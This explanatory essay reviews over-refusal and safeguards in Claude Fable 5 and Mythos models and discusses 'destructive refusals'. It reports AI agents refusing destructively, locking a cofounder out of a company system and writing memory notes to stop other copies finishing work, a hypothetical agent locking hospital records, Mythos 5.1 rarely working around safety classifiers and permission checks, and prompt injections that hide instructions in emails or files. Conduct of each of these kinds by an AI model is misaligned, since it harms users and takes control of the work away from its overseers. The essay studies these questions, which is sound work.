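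AI researchers have run into different restrictions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the biology and cybersecurity filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use them and had been consistent. It objects more strongly to safeguards on developing frontier language models.

A review of Fable 5's release, *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card*, defends the basic design. It argues that Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos, and that without the filters users would have had Opus for every request, so sending 5% of sessions to Opus still leaves them much better off. This is a good argument for most users, but a weaker one for a virologist, since nearly all of their questions may go to Opus anyway.

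### Which training produced the behaviour

Fable 5.1's low over-refusal rate is good evidence against the idea that a safe model has to refuse many harmless requests, but it does very little to explain why this model doesn't. Anthropic describes the training only in outline. It filtered and deduplicated the data, pretrained the model, and then used post-training to align its behaviour with Claude's constitution. Anthropic doesn't connect any safety result to a particular stage. *Behold Mythos!* likewise lists the previous version's training data and methods as undisclosed.

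Several explanations therefore fit the same figures. Early training on values might have helped, since Anthropic's researchers have experimented with training on documents about the constitution before chat training. Better examples in post-training might have helped instead. A more capable model may also understand more requests correctly, whatever its safety training. Comparisons between generations also shift somewhat, because Anthropic updates its tests and reruns older models on them.

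Comparing a full-scale model's helpful-only version with its finished version on ordinary work would show how much harmlessness training reduces usefulness, while holding pretraining and most of the model's ability constant. It wouldn't show whether moving that training earlier would make the loss smaller.

### Refusals that harm the user

An AI agent with access to a company's systems can do much more than withhold an answer, which is the only way a chat assistant can refuse. In November 2026, a group of AI agents locked a startup's cofounder out of the company's own AI system for more than 24 hours, starting a debate about what happens when agents take such actions.

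hadad (2026), in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, uses the term "destructive refusals" for this kind of behaviour. Another example is an agent that writes notes into its memory files to stop other copies from finishing the task. hadad doesn't object to refusals as such. The agent should stop and tell the user, and any further step, such as banning an account, should be up to the company that provides it.

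One reason is that other people can trigger a refusal. If an agent locks out users who appear to be doing something terrible, an attacker only has to plant a file that makes an innocent user look guilty. Developers also train models to hold firm when users plead or argue, because jailbreakers use the same tactics. hadad imagines an agent that mistakes routine maintenance for an attack and locks a hospital's medical records in the middle of operations. Real criminals can isolate their agents so that the agents have nothing to lock.

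Plaut's tests typically gave an outright refusal full marks for safety, and tests scored that way would miss all of this. An agent's safety score has to include what the agent did after declining.

hadad also counts Fable's switch to an older model as a destructive refusal when someone else causes it. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that an agent will read. If the hidden text mentions hacking, the filter may hand the job to Opus 4.8, which could be easier to fool. Anthropic has some evidence on this point. In Gray Swan's prompt injection test, attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs that fell back to Opus 4.8 and in four of 5,471 runs that stayed with Fable 5.1, or about 0.06% and 0.07%. The switch made no visible difference, though five successes are too few to rule one out. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who adapted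 to the fallback might do better.

The cofounder's colleague, simeon_c (2026), argues more radically in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that* that training against misuse was itself the cause. To resist skilled and persistent jailbreakers, a model needs to be more suspicious than any human is. The post compares the result to trauma. The model becomes paranoid about anything close to a forbidden subject and may then act against its own user. On this view, reducing misuse makes the model's own conduct worse, so the tradeoff is between two kinds of harmlessness, and helpfulness is lost as well.

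This is one person's interpretation of one incident, and nobody has compared those agents with a version that lacked the misuse training. When researchers trained models to comply with every request, some became more misaligned, so removing safety training does not reliably fix misalignment. Agents also misbehave because they are too eager to help. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked, Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish the user's task.

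The idea still has some support, because trained refusals spread to similar harmless requests. If a model is trained to respond with hostility towards the user, that hostility could spread in the same way. The problem would then be the response that training teaches, and a model that learned to stop and explain might resist misuse without becoming hostile to anyone.

simeon_c would remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including the filters, and keep the biology filters but drop the biology safeguards trained into the model. Part of the case rests on a weak test. If more than half of recent serious cyberattacks used proprietary models, the post argues, developers should remove the cybersecurity safeguards built into them. But the number of attacks that got through doesn't reveal how many the safeguards stopped.

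The experiments it proposes are more useful. One would measure how often agents act against the user on tasks ranging from nearly hacking to unrelated. simeon_c predicts a steep rise near hacking. That alone wouldn't identify the cause, since security tasks also give agents more powerful tools and more reason for suspicion. A second experiment would test models with more and less misuse training, each with a strict filter, a loose filter and no filter. If the extra misconduct appeared only in models with strong misuse training, whatever the filter, that would be the first real evidence for the theory.
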